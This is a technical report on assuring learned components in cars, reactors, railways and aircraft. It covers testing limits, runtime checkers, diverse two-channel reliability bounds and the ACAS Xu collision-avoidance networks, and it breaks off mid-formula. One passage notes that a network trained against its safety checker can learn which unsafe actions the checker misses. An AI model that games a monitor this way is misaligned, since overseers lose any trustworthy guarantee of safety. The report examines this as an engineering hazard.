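# Rules and domain knowledge as compensation for the weak guarantees of learned AI components

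## What a learned component cannot guarantee and where explicit knowledge can help

A learned component is a part of a technical system whose behaviour engineers fit to data instead of specifying by hand, such as a neural network that finds pedestrians in camera images. Such components are now used in cars, robots and medical devices, where a mistake can injure or kill. Tests measure how often a component was right on the inputs tested, but safety engineers usually ask for more. One response is to surround or constrain the component with explicit knowledge, meaning rules, equations, tables and logical formulas written so that a machine can apply them and a person can inspect them. Examples are the formula for braking distance and a speed limit in a program. How much of the missing assurance this knowledge supplies depends on where it enters the system and on the assumptions it relies on.

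### How engineers assure conventional safety software

*Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report from the US National Academies, describes the usual order of safety engineering. Well before anyone writes code, engineers list the hazards and estimate how likely and how severe each one is. They choose a mitigation for each and turn it into safety requirements, some for the whole system and some for its hardware or software. They then design and build the system to meet those requirements, check the result and monitor it in service. This check consists of verification, which establishes that they built the system correctly, and validation, which establishes that they built the right system.

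For a requirement such as keeping a train's doors shut above walking pace, an engineer can point to the lines of code that implement it, a reviewer can read them, and a tester can exercise every branch. If the program is small enough, a tool can prove that no sequence of inputs opens the doors above that speed. The hazard is linked to the requirement, the requirement to the code, and the code to the test, which engineers call traceability.

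Johnson and Butler, at NASA's Langley Research Center, argued in *Design for Validation* that formal proof is tractable only if designers shape the system for it, and reliability analysis only if few components interact, and in simple ways. Rueß and Burton (2022) write in *Safe AI* that traditional safety engineering also assumes a human operator who can take over, behaviour that repeats exactly when a test is repeated, a well-defined operating context, and a complete and correct specification before the system runs.

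### Which steps fail when behaviour comes from data

The first guarantee a learned component lacks is a complete specification. The National Academies describe its specification as a set of training examples. Nobody can collect an example for every combination of camera image and laser scan, so this specification always has gaps, and safety between the examples depends on the component interpolating sensibly. Sometimes it does not. One system for telling bears from dogs relied on snow in the background as its main evidence for a bear, and its training examples had never ruled that out.

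Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023) point out in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* that people turn to machine learning because they cannot program the function themselves. Anyone who could define "pedestrian" exactly in terms of pixels would hardly need the network, so the gap is not a result of careless engineering.

Traceability and review also fail, since no line of code corresponds to a requirement and a reader learns little from millions of numerical weights. *IDDMBSE* (2026) proposes a partial remedy in which engineers record learned components, system structure and requirements together in SysML, a modelling language for systems. This would link a whole network to the requirement it serves, but would not show which of the weights meet that requirement.

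Learned components can still be tested, but the tests give much weaker assurance than they do for conventional software. Testers of conventional software use coverage criteria, which are rules for deciding whether the tests have exercised every important part of a program. Researchers have tried to adapt these criteria to neural networks by counting how many neurons a test set activates, but a neuron lacks the clear meaning of a program variable, and Bensalem and colleagues report only a weak correlation between such counts and actual defects. Testers of conventional systems also save effort by testing the worst cases and inferring that the system will handle milder ones. Sifakis (2026), in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, cites simulation experiments against that inference, in which a driving system that handles a difficult traffic situation can fail in the easier one created by removing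 some of the other vehicles.

A constraint solver can sometimes prove that a network has a given property throughout a region of inputs. But according to Bensalem and colleagues, even approximate versions of this method only work up to about 10,000 hidden neurons, while the networks in real systems have millions. The property proved is usually that small disturbances to an input don't change the network's answer, which can be true even when the answer is wrong.

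Rueß and Burton conclude that the established standards for aviation and automotive software do not transfer readily to AI systems. One of the assumptions they list as broken is that a human can take over, since an automatic emergency brake has to act faster than any driver could.

### What failure-free tests can show

With proof and review mostly out of reach, the argument falls back on statistical evidence, a claim about failure frequency that somebody infers from tests and that holds only for conditions like those tested. The quantity of interest is often the probability of failure on demand, the chance that the component fails when a randomly chosen situation calls on it. Bensalem and colleagues write it for a network $N$ as

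$$\sum_x \mathbf{1}\{N(x) \neq f(x)\}\; O_p(x),$$

where $f(x)$ is the correct answer for input $x$ and $O_p(x)$ is the probability of meeting $x$ in use. The indicator $\mathbf{1}$ is one for a wrong answer and zero for a right one, so the sum adds up the probabilities of all the inputs the network gets wrong. Both $f$ and $O_p$ are uncertain in practice. The National Academies describe medical imaging systems that developers train on data from a university hospital and then install in a hospital with a very different mix of patients. There $O_p$ has changed, and the old error rate says little about the new one.

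Suppose the conditions do match, and that a component passes $n$ independent trials without a failure. If its true failure probability per trial is $p$, the chance of such a clean run is $(1-p)^n$. The largest $p$ that a clean run leaves plausible at 95% confidence is the one for which this chance drops to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

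By what statisticians call the rule of three, a thousand trials without a failure support no stronger claim than a failure rate of at most about 3 per thousand.

The same arithmetic applies to hours of operation. For a target of one failure per billion hours, $3/n = 10^{-9}$, so $n$ is 3 billion failure-free hours, or about 342,000 years. A fleet of 10,000 vehicles running day and night would need 34 years. A single failure raises the requirement to about 4.7 billion hours. After retraining, the network is strictly a new component, so someone has to argue that the old network's hours still count.

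These limits also apply to ordinary software. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) argued that statistical methods require exorbitant amounts of testing at the reliability that life-critical software needs. They found that reliability growth models, which extrapolate from the decline in failures as programmers fix bugs, still require excessive testing. They also found that running several separately written versions side by side does not solve the problem, because it works only if the versions fail independently, and no experiment can justify that assumption at such extreme reliability. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, likewise judged that the reliability levels anyone can claim with scientific justification are relatively modest.

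The result concerns extreme targets and is easy to apply too broadly. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that quantification is possible in at least one meaningful case, though not practical in every case. How much testing can establish depends on the failure rate required. He, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems*, quote a threshold of $10^{-9}$ per flight hour for aircraft but only $10^{-4}$ per item for robots that handle objects. By the rule of three, demonstrating the robot threshold takes about 30,000 handlings without a failure, which a warehouse could manage. Sifakis wants failure rates around $10^{-8}$ per hour for safety-critical tasks, which would still take about 34,000 years of failure-free operation to demonstrate.

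Conventional software avoids this problem because its assurance has never depended on test hours alone. That assurance comes mostly from design arguments and proofs, and very few of either are available for a learned component.

### What a conditional guarantee adds

A conditional guarantee is a proof that a property holds whenever listed assumptions are true. For example, a car travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) that decelerates at 5 m/s² needs $v^2/2a = 40$ metres to stop, plus 10 metres if the brakes take half a second to respond. If its automatic braking system detects a stationary obstacle more than 50 metres away, reacts within that half second and achieves that deceleration, the car stops in time. The proof covers every road and stationary obstacle for which these assumptions hold, including those never encountered in testing.

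Rueß and Burton give the general form. Let $S$ be a set of states that engineers know to be safe and $EB$ be emergency braking. The proof must show that $EB(S) \subseteq S$, meaning that braking from any state in $S$ leaves the car in $S$.

The guarantee holds only if its assumptions do. On ice, with a deceleration of 1 m/s², the same car needs 210 metres to stop. The proof for dry asphalt then no longer applies, and it gives no reason to expect that the car will stop in time even in most cases. Statistical evidence also depends on an unstated assumption, that test conditions match those in use. The conditional guarantee has the practical advantage that its assumptions are listed, so engineers can check them one at a time with ordinary methods such as measuring brakes on a test track.

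Engineers must still check the assumption that the system detects every obstacle at 50 metres. If a learned component does the detecting, the evidence for that assumption is weak. The National Academies describe the same problem for the operational domain, the set of conditions in which a system is meant to work and for which engineers argue its safety. A car whose safety argument covers only clear weather needs some way to recognise fog, and if that recogniser is a learned component, it will also make errors.

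### How far provable guarantees reach

Can anyone prove something useful about the learned component itself? Bensalem and colleagues answer that existing verification and testing methods do not achieve provable guarantees for such systems. What they consider achievable is a statement of the form

$$P(\mathit{err} \leq \epsilon) > 1 - \delta,$$

which means that, with confidence above $1-\delta$, the probability of an error is at most $\epsilon$. They do not expect a network to reach even this alone. It needs a runtime monitor, a second component that checks every input and warns when the network may be about to go wrong.

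To build the monitor the paper proposes, engineers run the network on known data and store the internal features behind each decision. They group similar cases and enclose each group in a box in feature space, noting how many cases it holds and whether the network was right about them. In operation, the monitor accepts a decision that falls in a box of good behaviour and rejects one that falls in a box of bad behaviour. Engineers can use the data points in a box to compute a standard statistical bound on its error rate. The paper suggests Hoeffding's inequality, which needs about 15,000 independent samples to establish with 95% confidence that the true error rate exceeds the observed one by no more than one percentage point. A second bound covers the chance that a future input lands in one of the boxes. The paper does not yet provide a guarantee, because it leaves combining the two bounds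 to future work.

Bensalem and colleagues acknowledge that this is weaker than a deterministic guarantee, which would exclude failures altogether but which they regard as infeasible in an uncertain environment. They also note that a monitor could trivially make the network safe by rejecting every input, but the network would then be useless. The drawbacks of any real monitor therefore include false interventions, in which it overrides acceptable actions.

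He and colleagues move the target from the component to the whole system in its environment. Under what they call provable probabilistic safety, developers prove that the residual risk, the expected failure rate over all the scenarios the system will meet, lies below a threshold $\theta$:

$$E[f(x)] < \theta, \qquad f(x) = 1 \text{ if scenario } x \text{ ends unsafely, else } 0.$$

Ordinary simulation testing estimates the same quantity, but the simulated traffic and car differ from the real ones, so the estimate can be far too low. A deterministic proof would require $f(x)=0$ in every scenario, which He and colleagues consider unachievable for systems that operate in many complex environments. As a compromise, they tolerate some failures and lower $\theta$ step by step as the system improves.

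This adds a clear system-level goal and a reason to publish a number, but it is a research programme. He and his colleagues prefer to describe the environment by probability distributions, because methods that state explicit assumptions about it tend to be overly cautious. Explicit assumptions do have that drawback, but any error in a distribution carries over to a bound computed from it, and data are thinnest for rare events, which matter most here. Better statistics alone seem unlikely to overcome the problem that Butler and Finelli described.

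### Five places where explicit knowledge can enter

Knowledge that people can state may enter at any of five points in the life of a learned component:

- In training, engineers reward agreement with a rule or a physical law; this makes the rule a soft constraint, which the component can still violate.
- In the structure of the output, they build the component so that it cannot produce a forbidden result, for example a steering angle beyond a fixed limit; this is a hard constraint.
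- In offline verification, they state a property before deployment and use a tool to prove that the trained network satisfies it for every input in some region.
- While the system runs, a checker, simpler than the learned component, tests each output against explicit rules.
- As a fallback, a backup controller that engineers have verified takes over when the learned component approaches danger.

The first point is the easiest to make and supports the fewest conclusions. Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and reward, maximises reward on average, and Sifakis stresses that this does not ensure that a safety condition always holds.

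Combining a checker with a fallback can change the argument much more. In Rueß and Burton's emergency braking example, a monitor tests whether the proposed action is safe and switches to a conventional controller if it is not. Engineers develop the monitor, switch and controller by traditional methods, which takes the AI component off the safety-critical path. Rueß and Burton think the approach suits only a rather small class of automated functions with some learning added, and not systems that act autonomously and keep learning in open environments. The difficulty is that someone has to define "safe" for the monitor, and in an open environment that definition was missing to begin with.

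### Who argues for the combination, and what "compensation" means

Mattioli, Pedroza and colleagues (2022) come from industry and applied research, including the electronics group Thales and the carmaker Renault. In *Combining Data-Driven and Knowledge-Based AI Paradigms for Engineering AI-Based Safety-Critical Systems*, they argue that putting AI components soundly into safety-critical systems requires revisiting all the engineering disciplines involved and considering the quality of knowledge as well as the quality of data. The properties they want to secure include specifiability, traceability and provability, which are lost when behaviour is learned from data.

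Sifakis, of the Verimag laboratory in France, argues that learning made machines able to perceive, but that planning requires knowledge in a formal representation. A vehicle must keep certain conditions true at every moment while other road users do things it does not control, and it needs such knowledge to reason reliably about this. Explicit knowledge would also let an examiner establish whether a system broke a rule it had or never had the rule. He suggests that using such knowledge may be the only way to compensate for the insufficient guarantees of AI, but calls it "merely a potential avenue, not a proven solution."

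In this report, an arrangement compensates for the weak guarantees of a learned component if it supports a stronger claim about the whole system than the component's own evidence does. Part of that claim must rest on something else that can be examined.

Suppose a learned planner chooses a car's speed and has chosen acceptably in 99.9% of tests. A checker computes the stopping distance and overrides any speed at which the car could not stop within the free distance measured by its sensors. The checker guarantees that the car never drives too fast to stop within that measured distance, provided that the brakes perform as assumed and the checker itself works correctly. This guarantee is stronger than the 99.9% test result because it rests on a formula, a brake test and a short program, all of which can be inspected. The checker compensates for the planner's errors, but if a neural network measures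 the free distance, that network's errors still need to be compensated for.

The definition excludes several similar measures. Another million test kilometres strengthen the evidence about the component but do not add anything separate from it. A second network trained on the same data may well fail on the same inputs, and how much a checker reduces the probability of failure depends largely on whether the two channels fail together. A rule that engineers used only in training may improve the component, perhaps considerably, but the claim about the finished system still rests on tests of the component.

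## A simple checker beside a complex channel: railway signalling and reactor protection

Engineers were setting simple checkers beside complex programs before the method was used with neural networks. Two early cases are ELEKTRA, an Austrian railway signalling system, and the protection system of the British nuclear reactor Sizewell B. Engineers specified every part of both systems by hand, with no learned components. ELEKTRA shows the origin of the pattern, and Sizewell B led to a theory of how much safety a simple second channel adds.

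### How ELEKTRA checks a command

An interlocking controls the points and signals of a railway station. When a signaller requests a route for a train, the interlocking moves and locks the points along the route, confirms that the track is free, and only then clears the signal. It must never clear two trains for conflicting routes.

Alcatel Austria began developing ELEKTRA in 1985. *The ELEKTRA railway signalling system* (Kantz and Koza, 1995) describes a two-channel system that relies on design diversity. Engineers deliberately build the channels in different ways so that a design mistake in one is unlikely to recur in the other. The logic channel is a procedural program, a sequence of instructions that processes the signaller's commands. The second channel is called the safety bag, a term that safety standards also use. It is a rule-based expert system, which applies if-then rules to the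 current state of the station. A command takes effect only if the safety bag approves it.

Suppose a signaller requests a route into platform 3 while another train is standing there, and a programming error makes the logic channel accept the request and propose a green signal. The safety bag checks the proposal against a rule such as "a signal may show green only if every track section on the route is free", finds an occupied section and withholds approval, so the signal stays red. The checker can be simpler than the program it checks because such rules don't cover how to find a route or in what order to move the points.

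Two teams that write the same procedure from the same description may well forget the same case, and using two programming paradigms is meant to make this less likely. A procedural programmer decides which step comes next, while a rule author decides which conditions must hold, and these tasks invite different mistakes. In *A discussion of practices for enhancing diversity in software designs*, Littlewood and Strigini (2000) describe the causal chain designers hope for: different tasks lead to different mistakes, which lead to different faults in the programs, which lead to failures on different occasions. Statistical evidence for the chain is lacking, because there are too many possible combinations of methods to test and a result from one project may not hold in the next. They regard simply separating the two development efforts as the most basic measure. They also broadly accept that differences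 in requirements and high-level design help more than, for example, writing one version in C and the other in assembly language. ELEKTRA's two paradigms change how the developers state the problem, so on this view they are among the more promising choices.

To handle physical faults, ELEKTRA runs on triplicated hardware and can recover a failed unit while the system keeps working. Triplication does not protect against design faults, because three copies of one program contain the same error.

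The first ELEKTRA installation went into operation in 1989, and Kantz and Koza counted about 15 by 1995. Alcatel delivered one with 188 points to the Wels marshalling yard in January 2002. The company said it was the largest electronic interlocking in Austria, according to Progressive Railroading's *Austrian Railways selects Alcatel for electronic interlocking system* (2002). Thales' product page *LockTrac 6111 ESTW L90* lists ELEKTRA with "two different software channels" and claims the highest safety integrity level, SIL 4. For a function that works continuously, SIL 4 means less than one dangerous failure per 100 million hours.

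This record shows that the design is practical and that railways kept buying it, but it cannot establish a failure rate that low. Even if all 15 installations had run from 1989 to 1995 without a dangerous failure, they would have accumulated only about 790,000 hours. By the rule of three, that would support an upper bound of about 4 dangerous failures per million hours, several hundred times the SIL 4 limit, so the rest of the assurance has to come from the design.

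### Sizewell B and the trouble with multiplying

In the early 1990s, assessors had to quantify the reliability of such a design at the Sizewell B nuclear power station. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) describes the two systems there that can trip the reactor (shut it down safely). The primary system is software of about 100,000 lines that decides when to trip, tests its own hardware and manages its redundant parts. Nobody thought it plausible to claim that a program of that size was free of faults. Its probability of failure on demand was required to be no worse than 1 in 1,000. The secondary system is hard-wired, does much less and does not depend on software to work correctly.

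Either system alone can trip the reactor, an arrangement engineers call one-out-of-two. In ELEKTRA, both channels must agree before a signal clears. The two arrangements are equivalent for safety, because one working channel is enough to stop the reactor or hold the signal at red.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) ranks such pairings by how much the technologies differ. In its *Diversity Strategies for Nuclear Power Plant Instrumentation and Control Systems* (2010), the first family of strategies pairs fundamentally different technologies, such as analogue and digital equipment. Another pairs distinct digital technologies, such as a microprocessor and a programmable logic chip, and the last pairs two makes of microprocessor. These strategies guard against common-cause failure, in which one design error disables every redundant channel at once. The NRC's *Branch Technical Position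 7-19* (2024) still gives reviewers separate guidance on latent design defects in digital systems.

Two channels that each fail on 1% of demands will fail together on 0.01% (1% of 1%) only if their failures are independent. If both fail on the same hard 1% of demands, the pair still fails on 1% and the second channel adds no protection.

Even a partial overlap in failures can make a pair of channels much less reliable than their separate failure rates suggest. Suppose a tenth of all demands are hard, and each channel fails on 10% of the hard ones and never on the others. Each channel then fails on 1% of demands overall. If the channels fail independently on any given demand, both fail on 10% × 10% = 1% of the hard demands, or 0.1% of all demands. That is ten times the 0.01% predicted by multiplying their overall failure rates.

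The general formula that Littlewood and Rushby quote uses a difficulty function. Let $\theta_A(x)$ be the chance that a program developed as channel A was developed fails on demand $x$, and define $\theta_B(x)$ likewise. Averaged over the demands that occur in operation, the probability that both fail is

$$E[\theta_A\theta_B] = \mathit{pfd}_A \times \mathit{pfd}_B + \mathrm{Cov}(\theta_A,\theta_B),$$

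where $\mathit{pfd}$ is a channel's probability of failure on demand. The covariance is positive when both channels find the same demands difficult. It would be negative if each were strong where the other is weak, which is the ideal that designers of diverse systems pursue. Littlewood and Strigini point out that designers seldom know enough about their own methods to choose them that way, and assessors typically do not know the covariance either.

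Even so, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini conclude in *Modelling software design diversity* that diversity can be expected to increase reliability over a single version, but that people disagree about how much. Airbus flight control systems combine diverse channels and have flown for many years with apparently no critical failure where diversity protects them. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2017), in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, caution that software of such quality may fail so rarely that the diversity has rarely been needed. Such a record also takes years of service to build, so it can't help anyone decide whether to switch on a new system.

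### Asking whether the simple channel can fail at all

Littlewood and Rushby get rid of the covariance by asking whether the simple channel B can fail at all, rather than how often it fails. They call a channel perfect if it would never violate the critical safety properties, however long it operated. Let $p_A$ be the probability that the complex channel A fails on a random demand and $p_B$ the probability that B is imperfect. $p_B$ can be thought of as the proportion of versions with at least one safety-critical fault, among all the versions of B that comparable teams might have produced with the same methods.

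When A succeeds on a demand, the system is safe. It is also safe when A fails and B is perfect, because B then acts correctly. The only dangerous combination is a failure of A together with an imperfect B. Littlewood and Rushby assume the worst about that combination, namely that an imperfect B fails whenever A does. This gives

$$P(\text{system fails}) \le P(A \text{ fails and } B \text{ is imperfect}) = P(A \text{ fails} \mid B \text{ is imperfect}) \times p_B = p_A \times p_B.$$

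The last step replaces $P(A \text{ fails} \mid B \text{ is imperfect})$ with $p_A$. This is legitimate because B's imperfection is a property of B as a whole, the same for every demand, so it gives no information about whether A will fail on the present demand. A failure of B on the present demand would give such information, because it would suggest that the demand is hard.

If A fails on 1 demand in 100 and the probability that B is imperfect is 1 in 1,000, the system fails on at most 1 demand in 100,000. By the rule of three, showing this by testing the whole system would take about 300,000 demands without a failure. The bound needs only modest testing of A and an argument that B is very likely to be perfect.

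The product is an average over possible versions of B, though it is easy to misread as a steady failure rate. Under the pessimistic assumption, 999 out of 1,000 possible versions would never let a failure through, and the remaining one might not help at all. A manufacturer that installs one version in 10,000 machines therefore has either a perfect checker or a faulty one in all of them.

Evidence for a small $p_B$ comes from a simple design, an exact specification, a formal proof that the implementation satisfies it, and tests without a failure. Even one failure in a final test refutes the claim of perfection, and engineers then have to replace the whole channel. Littlewood and Rushby consider values between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000 credible, but they admit that nobody has experience in assessing such probabilities and that they have little idea what values would emerge in practice. The inequality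 is a theorem, but the value of $p_B$ depends on expert judgement, although channel B is small enough for experts to examine.

### When an assessor's doubts are linked

The derivation treats $p_A$ and $p_B$ as known. A real assessor is uncertain about both, and these uncertainties can be connected. If channel A fails in a test, for example, the assessor may wonder whether the developers understood the requirements, and that doubt also applies to channel B.

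Suppose the assessor is 99% sure that the developers understood the requirements, in which case $p_A$ and $p_B$ are both 1 in 1,000. In the remaining 1% of cases both are 1 in 10. The average value of each is then about 0.002, and multiplying the averages gives about 4 failures per million demands. The correct calculation multiplies within each case and averages afterwards:

$$0.99 \times 10^{-6} + 0.01 \times 10^{-2} \approx 10^{-4},$$

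or about 100 failures per million. A 1% doubt shared by both channels has made the result 25 times worse.

In principle the assessor could describe these beliefs with a joint probability distribution over $p_A$ and $p_B$, but people find that very hard. Littlewood and Rushby argue that the doubts can only be linked through something the channels have in common, such as a misunderstood requirement or a shared part. They therefore collect all such worries in a third number, $C$, the probability that a common fault exists, and assume that a common fault always makes the system fail. The bound becomes

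$$P(\text{system fails}) \le C + (1-C) \times P_A \times P_B,$$

where $P_A$ and $P_B$ are the assessor's average values for the two channels when there is no common fault.

With $C = 10^{-5}$, $P_A = 10^{-3}$ and $P_B = 10^{-2}$, the system bound is about $2\times10^{-5}$. Rushby's *On the reliability of Monitored Systems* uses a smaller probability of imperfection, $P_B = 10^{-3}$, and gets about $1.1\times10^{-5}$. Improving both channels to $10^{-4}$ would reduce their product to $10^{-8}$, but the bound would remain just above $10^{-5}$. Once the product is small, further work on either channel barely lowers the bound unless $C$ also falls. British practice reflects this by recommending that nobody claim a figure below $10^{-5}$ for common-cause faults in civil nuclear systems.

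Littlewood and Rushby leave open whether people should distrust claims of much higher reliability or whether $C$ is too crude. They mention an alternative by Littlewood and Povyakalo that does not require the assessor to say how the doubts are linked. An assessor who is 95% confident that $p_A$ is below $10^{-4}$ and 90% confident that $p_B$ is below $10^{-4}$ can be 85% confident that the system's failure probability is below $10^{-8}$. In their phrase, the assessor can "multiply the claims and add the doubts". A regulator may not accept the remaining 15% doubt.

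### Settling for "quasi-perfect"

Perfection is also hard to support with tests, because a perfect channel and one that fails once in a billion demands are both likely to run for a long time without failing. In earlier work, Zhao and colleagues found that with weak starting assumptions, even infinitely many successful tests need not raise confidence in perfection.

Their remedy is to stop distinguishing the two cases. A channel is quasi-perfect if its probability of failure on demand is at most some small number $\varepsilon$. They illustrate the choice with a reactor that makes about two demands a year on its protection system for 50 years. For 99% confidence that none of the 100 demands leads to a failure, $\varepsilon$ should be about $10^{-4}$. With $p_B$ now the probability that B is not quasi-perfect, the bound is

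$$P(\text{system fails}) \le \varepsilon(1-p_B) + p_A\,p_B.$$

The new first term covers the case where B is quasi-perfect. The system can fail only when B fails, so in this case it fails with probability at most $\varepsilon$. The second term is the old bound for when B is not quasi-perfect. Setting $\varepsilon = 0$ gives Littlewood and Rushby's result.

With $\varepsilon = 10^{-7}$, $p_A = 10^{-5}$ and $p_B = 10^{-2}$, the bound is about $2\times10^{-7}$, twice the value for strict perfection. With the reactor's $\varepsilon$ of $10^{-4}$, however, the earlier example of 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000 would give about 1 in 9,000 instead of 1 in 100,000. An engineer who wants a strong claim about the system still needs a very small $\varepsilon$, and more evidence to support it.

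The number of failure-free demands needed can be impractically large. In one set of illustrative figures, with $\varepsilon = 10^{-6}$ and a sceptical assessor, the upper bound on the probability that B is not quasi-perfect starts at 78%. It is still 74% after 100,000 failure-free demands and falls to about 0.01% only after 10 million. For an assessor who starts with much more confidence in B, for example from proof and review, the bound starts at 10% and falls to 2.5% after 100,000 demands. Testing of realistic length can strengthen a good design argument for the checker, but it does not replace one.

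### False interventions and monitored aircraft systems

A second channel that can stop the system may also stop it when there is no danger. Littlewood and Rushby call a missed danger a Type 1 failure and a false intervention a Type 2 failure. A reactor protection system can miss a danger only when one arises, perhaps a few times a year, but it can raise a false alarm at any moment. A checker that runs ten times a second makes 36,000 checks an hour, so even one false alarm per million checks would cause an unnecessary shutdown about every 28 hours.

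Reactors and trains at least have a safe state to go to. An aircraft in flight cannot simply stop, so engineers use a monitored architecture, in which an operational channel does all the work and a simpler monitor raises an alarm if that channel violates a safety property. Other equipment then ignores the faulty channel and takes over its function. Littlewood and Rushby bound the risk per hour by

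$$c_1(M_1 + F_A P_{B1}) + c_2(M_2 + F_{B2} P_{B2}).$$

Here $c_1$ is the cost of a missed failure and $c_2$ is the cost of a false alarm. $F_A$ is the operational channel's failure rate, and $P_{B1}$ is the probability that the monitor is imperfect at catching failures. $P_{B2}$ is the probability that the monitor is capable of false alarms, and $F_{B2}$ is how often it raises them if it is. $M_1$ and $M_2$ cover failures of anything the two channels share, such as a sensor.

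For missed failures, a $P_{B1}$ of 1 in 1,000 removes most of the risk, provided that $M_1$ is small. The monitor also introduces a new risk of false alarms. If these have serious consequences, $P_{B2}$ may have to be as low as 1 in a million, though a higher value would be acceptable if tests showed that even an imperfect monitor rarely raises a false alarm. Rushby notes that the formula may justify a suggestion in aircraft guidelines to pair a monitor developed to the strictest level with an operational channel developed to a more moderate one.

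An incident on 8 February 2005 shows how such monitors can go wrong. An Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London lost two engines because the tanks feeding them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. The fuel computer that the system had selected as the healthier was generating correct pump commands but could not transmit them. Separate equipment detected the low fuel level, but the warning computer ignored that signal unless both fuel computers had failed, probably to prevent false alarms. The crew landed safely in Amsterdam. Littlewood and Rushby suggest monitoring how the fuel is distributed among the tanks, which would have revealed the problem much earlier and seems unlikely to cause false alarms.

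The other incident was a false intervention. On 12 May 1997 American Airlines Flight 903, an Airbus A300, stalled repeatedly. A monitor treated any roll rate above 40 degrees per second as implausible and therefore as a sign of a faulty data connection. The aircraft really was rolling that fast, but the monitor triggered a reset, which blanked the pilots' displays while they were trying to recover control. The monitor followed its rule, so a proof that it implemented the rule correctly would not have prevented the reset.

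### Replacing channel A with a learned component

Littlewood and Rushby had conventionally engineered software in mind for channel A, but their proof uses only A's probability of failure on demand. It doesn't require a specification, readable code or a proof of correctness for A, all of which a learned component lacks. In theory, the bound still holds if A is a neural network.

The weak point is $p_A$. Littlewood and Rushby consider random testing feasible for values down to about 1 in 10,000, provided the tests match real operation and someone can reliably judge the answers. Each demand must also be independent of the last. Zhao and colleagues think this assumption is reasonable for a reactor, where demands are typically months apart. Successive camera images in a car are a fraction of a second apart and nearly identical, so a million of them are not a million independent tests.

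The operational domain can also drift. Suppose engineers measured $p_A$ as 1 in 100, but after a change of season or a move to a new city the network fails on 1 demand in 5. With $p_B$ still at 1 in 1,000, the bound rises from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 5,000. Even if the network failed every time, the bound would be no worse than 1 in 1,000, because $p_B$ does not depend on the network. This is an advantage over a system whose safety case rests entirely on the network's test record, but it lasts only while the checker's own assumptions hold. For example, a stopping-distance rule calibrated on dry asphalt becomes an imperfect checker when the road freezes.

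Training can also invalidate the proof. If developers train the network with the checker running and penalise it for each override, the network can learn which unsafe actions the checker misses. It will then fail more often if B has a fault than if B has none, so $p_A$ can no longer replace $P(A \text{ fails} \mid B \text{ is imperfect})$. Developers can avoid this by keeping the checker's verdicts out of training.

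Shared sensors are probably a greater obstacle. Nuclear engineers commonly base separate channels on different physical quantities, such as temperature and pressure. A learned driving planner and its checker often depend on the same account of what is on the road. If a neural network supplies that account and misses 1 obstacle in 1,000, neither channel can react to the missed one. This shared failure alone contributes 1 in 1,000, a hundred times the 1 in 100,000 that the two channels would otherwise achieve. Conventional systems are vulnerable too, as in a 2008 accident, cited by Littlewood and Rushby, in which an Airbus A330's software mishandled spikes in its angle-of-attack data and had no diverse backup. Giving the checker a separate range sensor would reduce shared failures, at least for obstacles that the sensor can detect.

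A perfect checker never violates the critical safety properties, so its specification must state them correctly. An interlocking's rules can refer to points, signals and track sections, whose states the equipment reports directly, but applying the rule "Do not hit a pedestrian" requires recognising pedestrians, which only the learned component can do. Engineers can substitute a property that is easier to measure, as the designers of the A300's monitor did with roll rate, but a substitute matches the real danger better in some situations than in others. Littlewood and Rushby therefore treat the substitute's accuracy as a matter of reliability, not perfection. If the substitute tends to fail in the same situations as the network, the assessor again has two fallible channels and an unknown covariance.

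## An aircraft collision-avoidance network with a reference table to fall back on

Most learned components lack a complete specification, but a few have one because engineers trained them to copy something that already existed. The best-studied example comes from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system in the ACAS X family for drones and air taxis. Its designers computed its decisions as very large tables, and researchers then trained neural networks to reproduce those tables in less memory. Engineers can therefore compare a network with the table it replaces and use the table wherever the two differ.

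### Seven inputs and five advisories

ACAS Xu uses seven inputs to describe an encounter between the aircraft that carries it, called the ownship, and an intruder: the distance $\rho$ between the aircraft, the angle $\theta$ from the ownship to the intruder, the intruder's relative heading $\psi$, the two speeds, the time $\tau$ until the aircraft lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. Once a second it issues one of five advisories. "Clear of conflict" requires no action, "weak left" and "weak right" mean a turn of 1.5 degrees per second, and "strong left" and "strong right" mean 3 degrees per second.

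To compute the tables, the designers modelled the encounter as a Markov decision process, in which each action can lead to several next states with known probabilities. They then used dynamic programming to assign a cost to each advisory in each state on a grid, accounting for the states that may follow and the best decisions available there. In flight, the system looks up the current state and issues the advisory with the lowest cost.

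A grid over so many inputs is very large. Damour and colleagues (2021) give the size of the tables as 4 GB in *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System*. That would fit on a phone, but few memory chips of this size meet the requirements for aircraft electronics.

Researchers at Stanford proposed replacing the tables with 45 small networks, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of $\tau$. Each network takes the other five inputs, passes them through six layers of 50 neurons and outputs five scores. Each has 13,305 adjustable numbers, so all 45 take up about 2.4 MB at four bytes per number. *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization* (2021) also gives 2.4 MB, though it puts the original tables at 2 GB. Damour and colleagues' figure of 150 MB for the networks is hard to reconcile with this count. Their co-author Pagetti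 later gave 3 MB in *CertifAI* (2023).

### Proving agreement box by box

Damour and colleagues wanted to find the states where the network differs from the table before any flight, and to keep the original table entries for those states as a "safety net". The safety net supplies the advisory in states where nobody has proved the network correct. Unlike a backup controller for continuous control, it doesn't have to recover an aircraft from a dangerous state that the network has already caused.

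They begin by dividing the input space into boxes whose edges run between neighbouring grid values. With both speeds fixed and $\tau$ set to zero, meaning that the aircraft are already at the same altitude, only distance, angle and heading vary. This gives 304,000 three-dimensional boxes. For each box $l$ they then try to prove

$$\mathit{decisions}_{NN}(l) \subseteq \mathit{decisions}_{LUT}(l),$$

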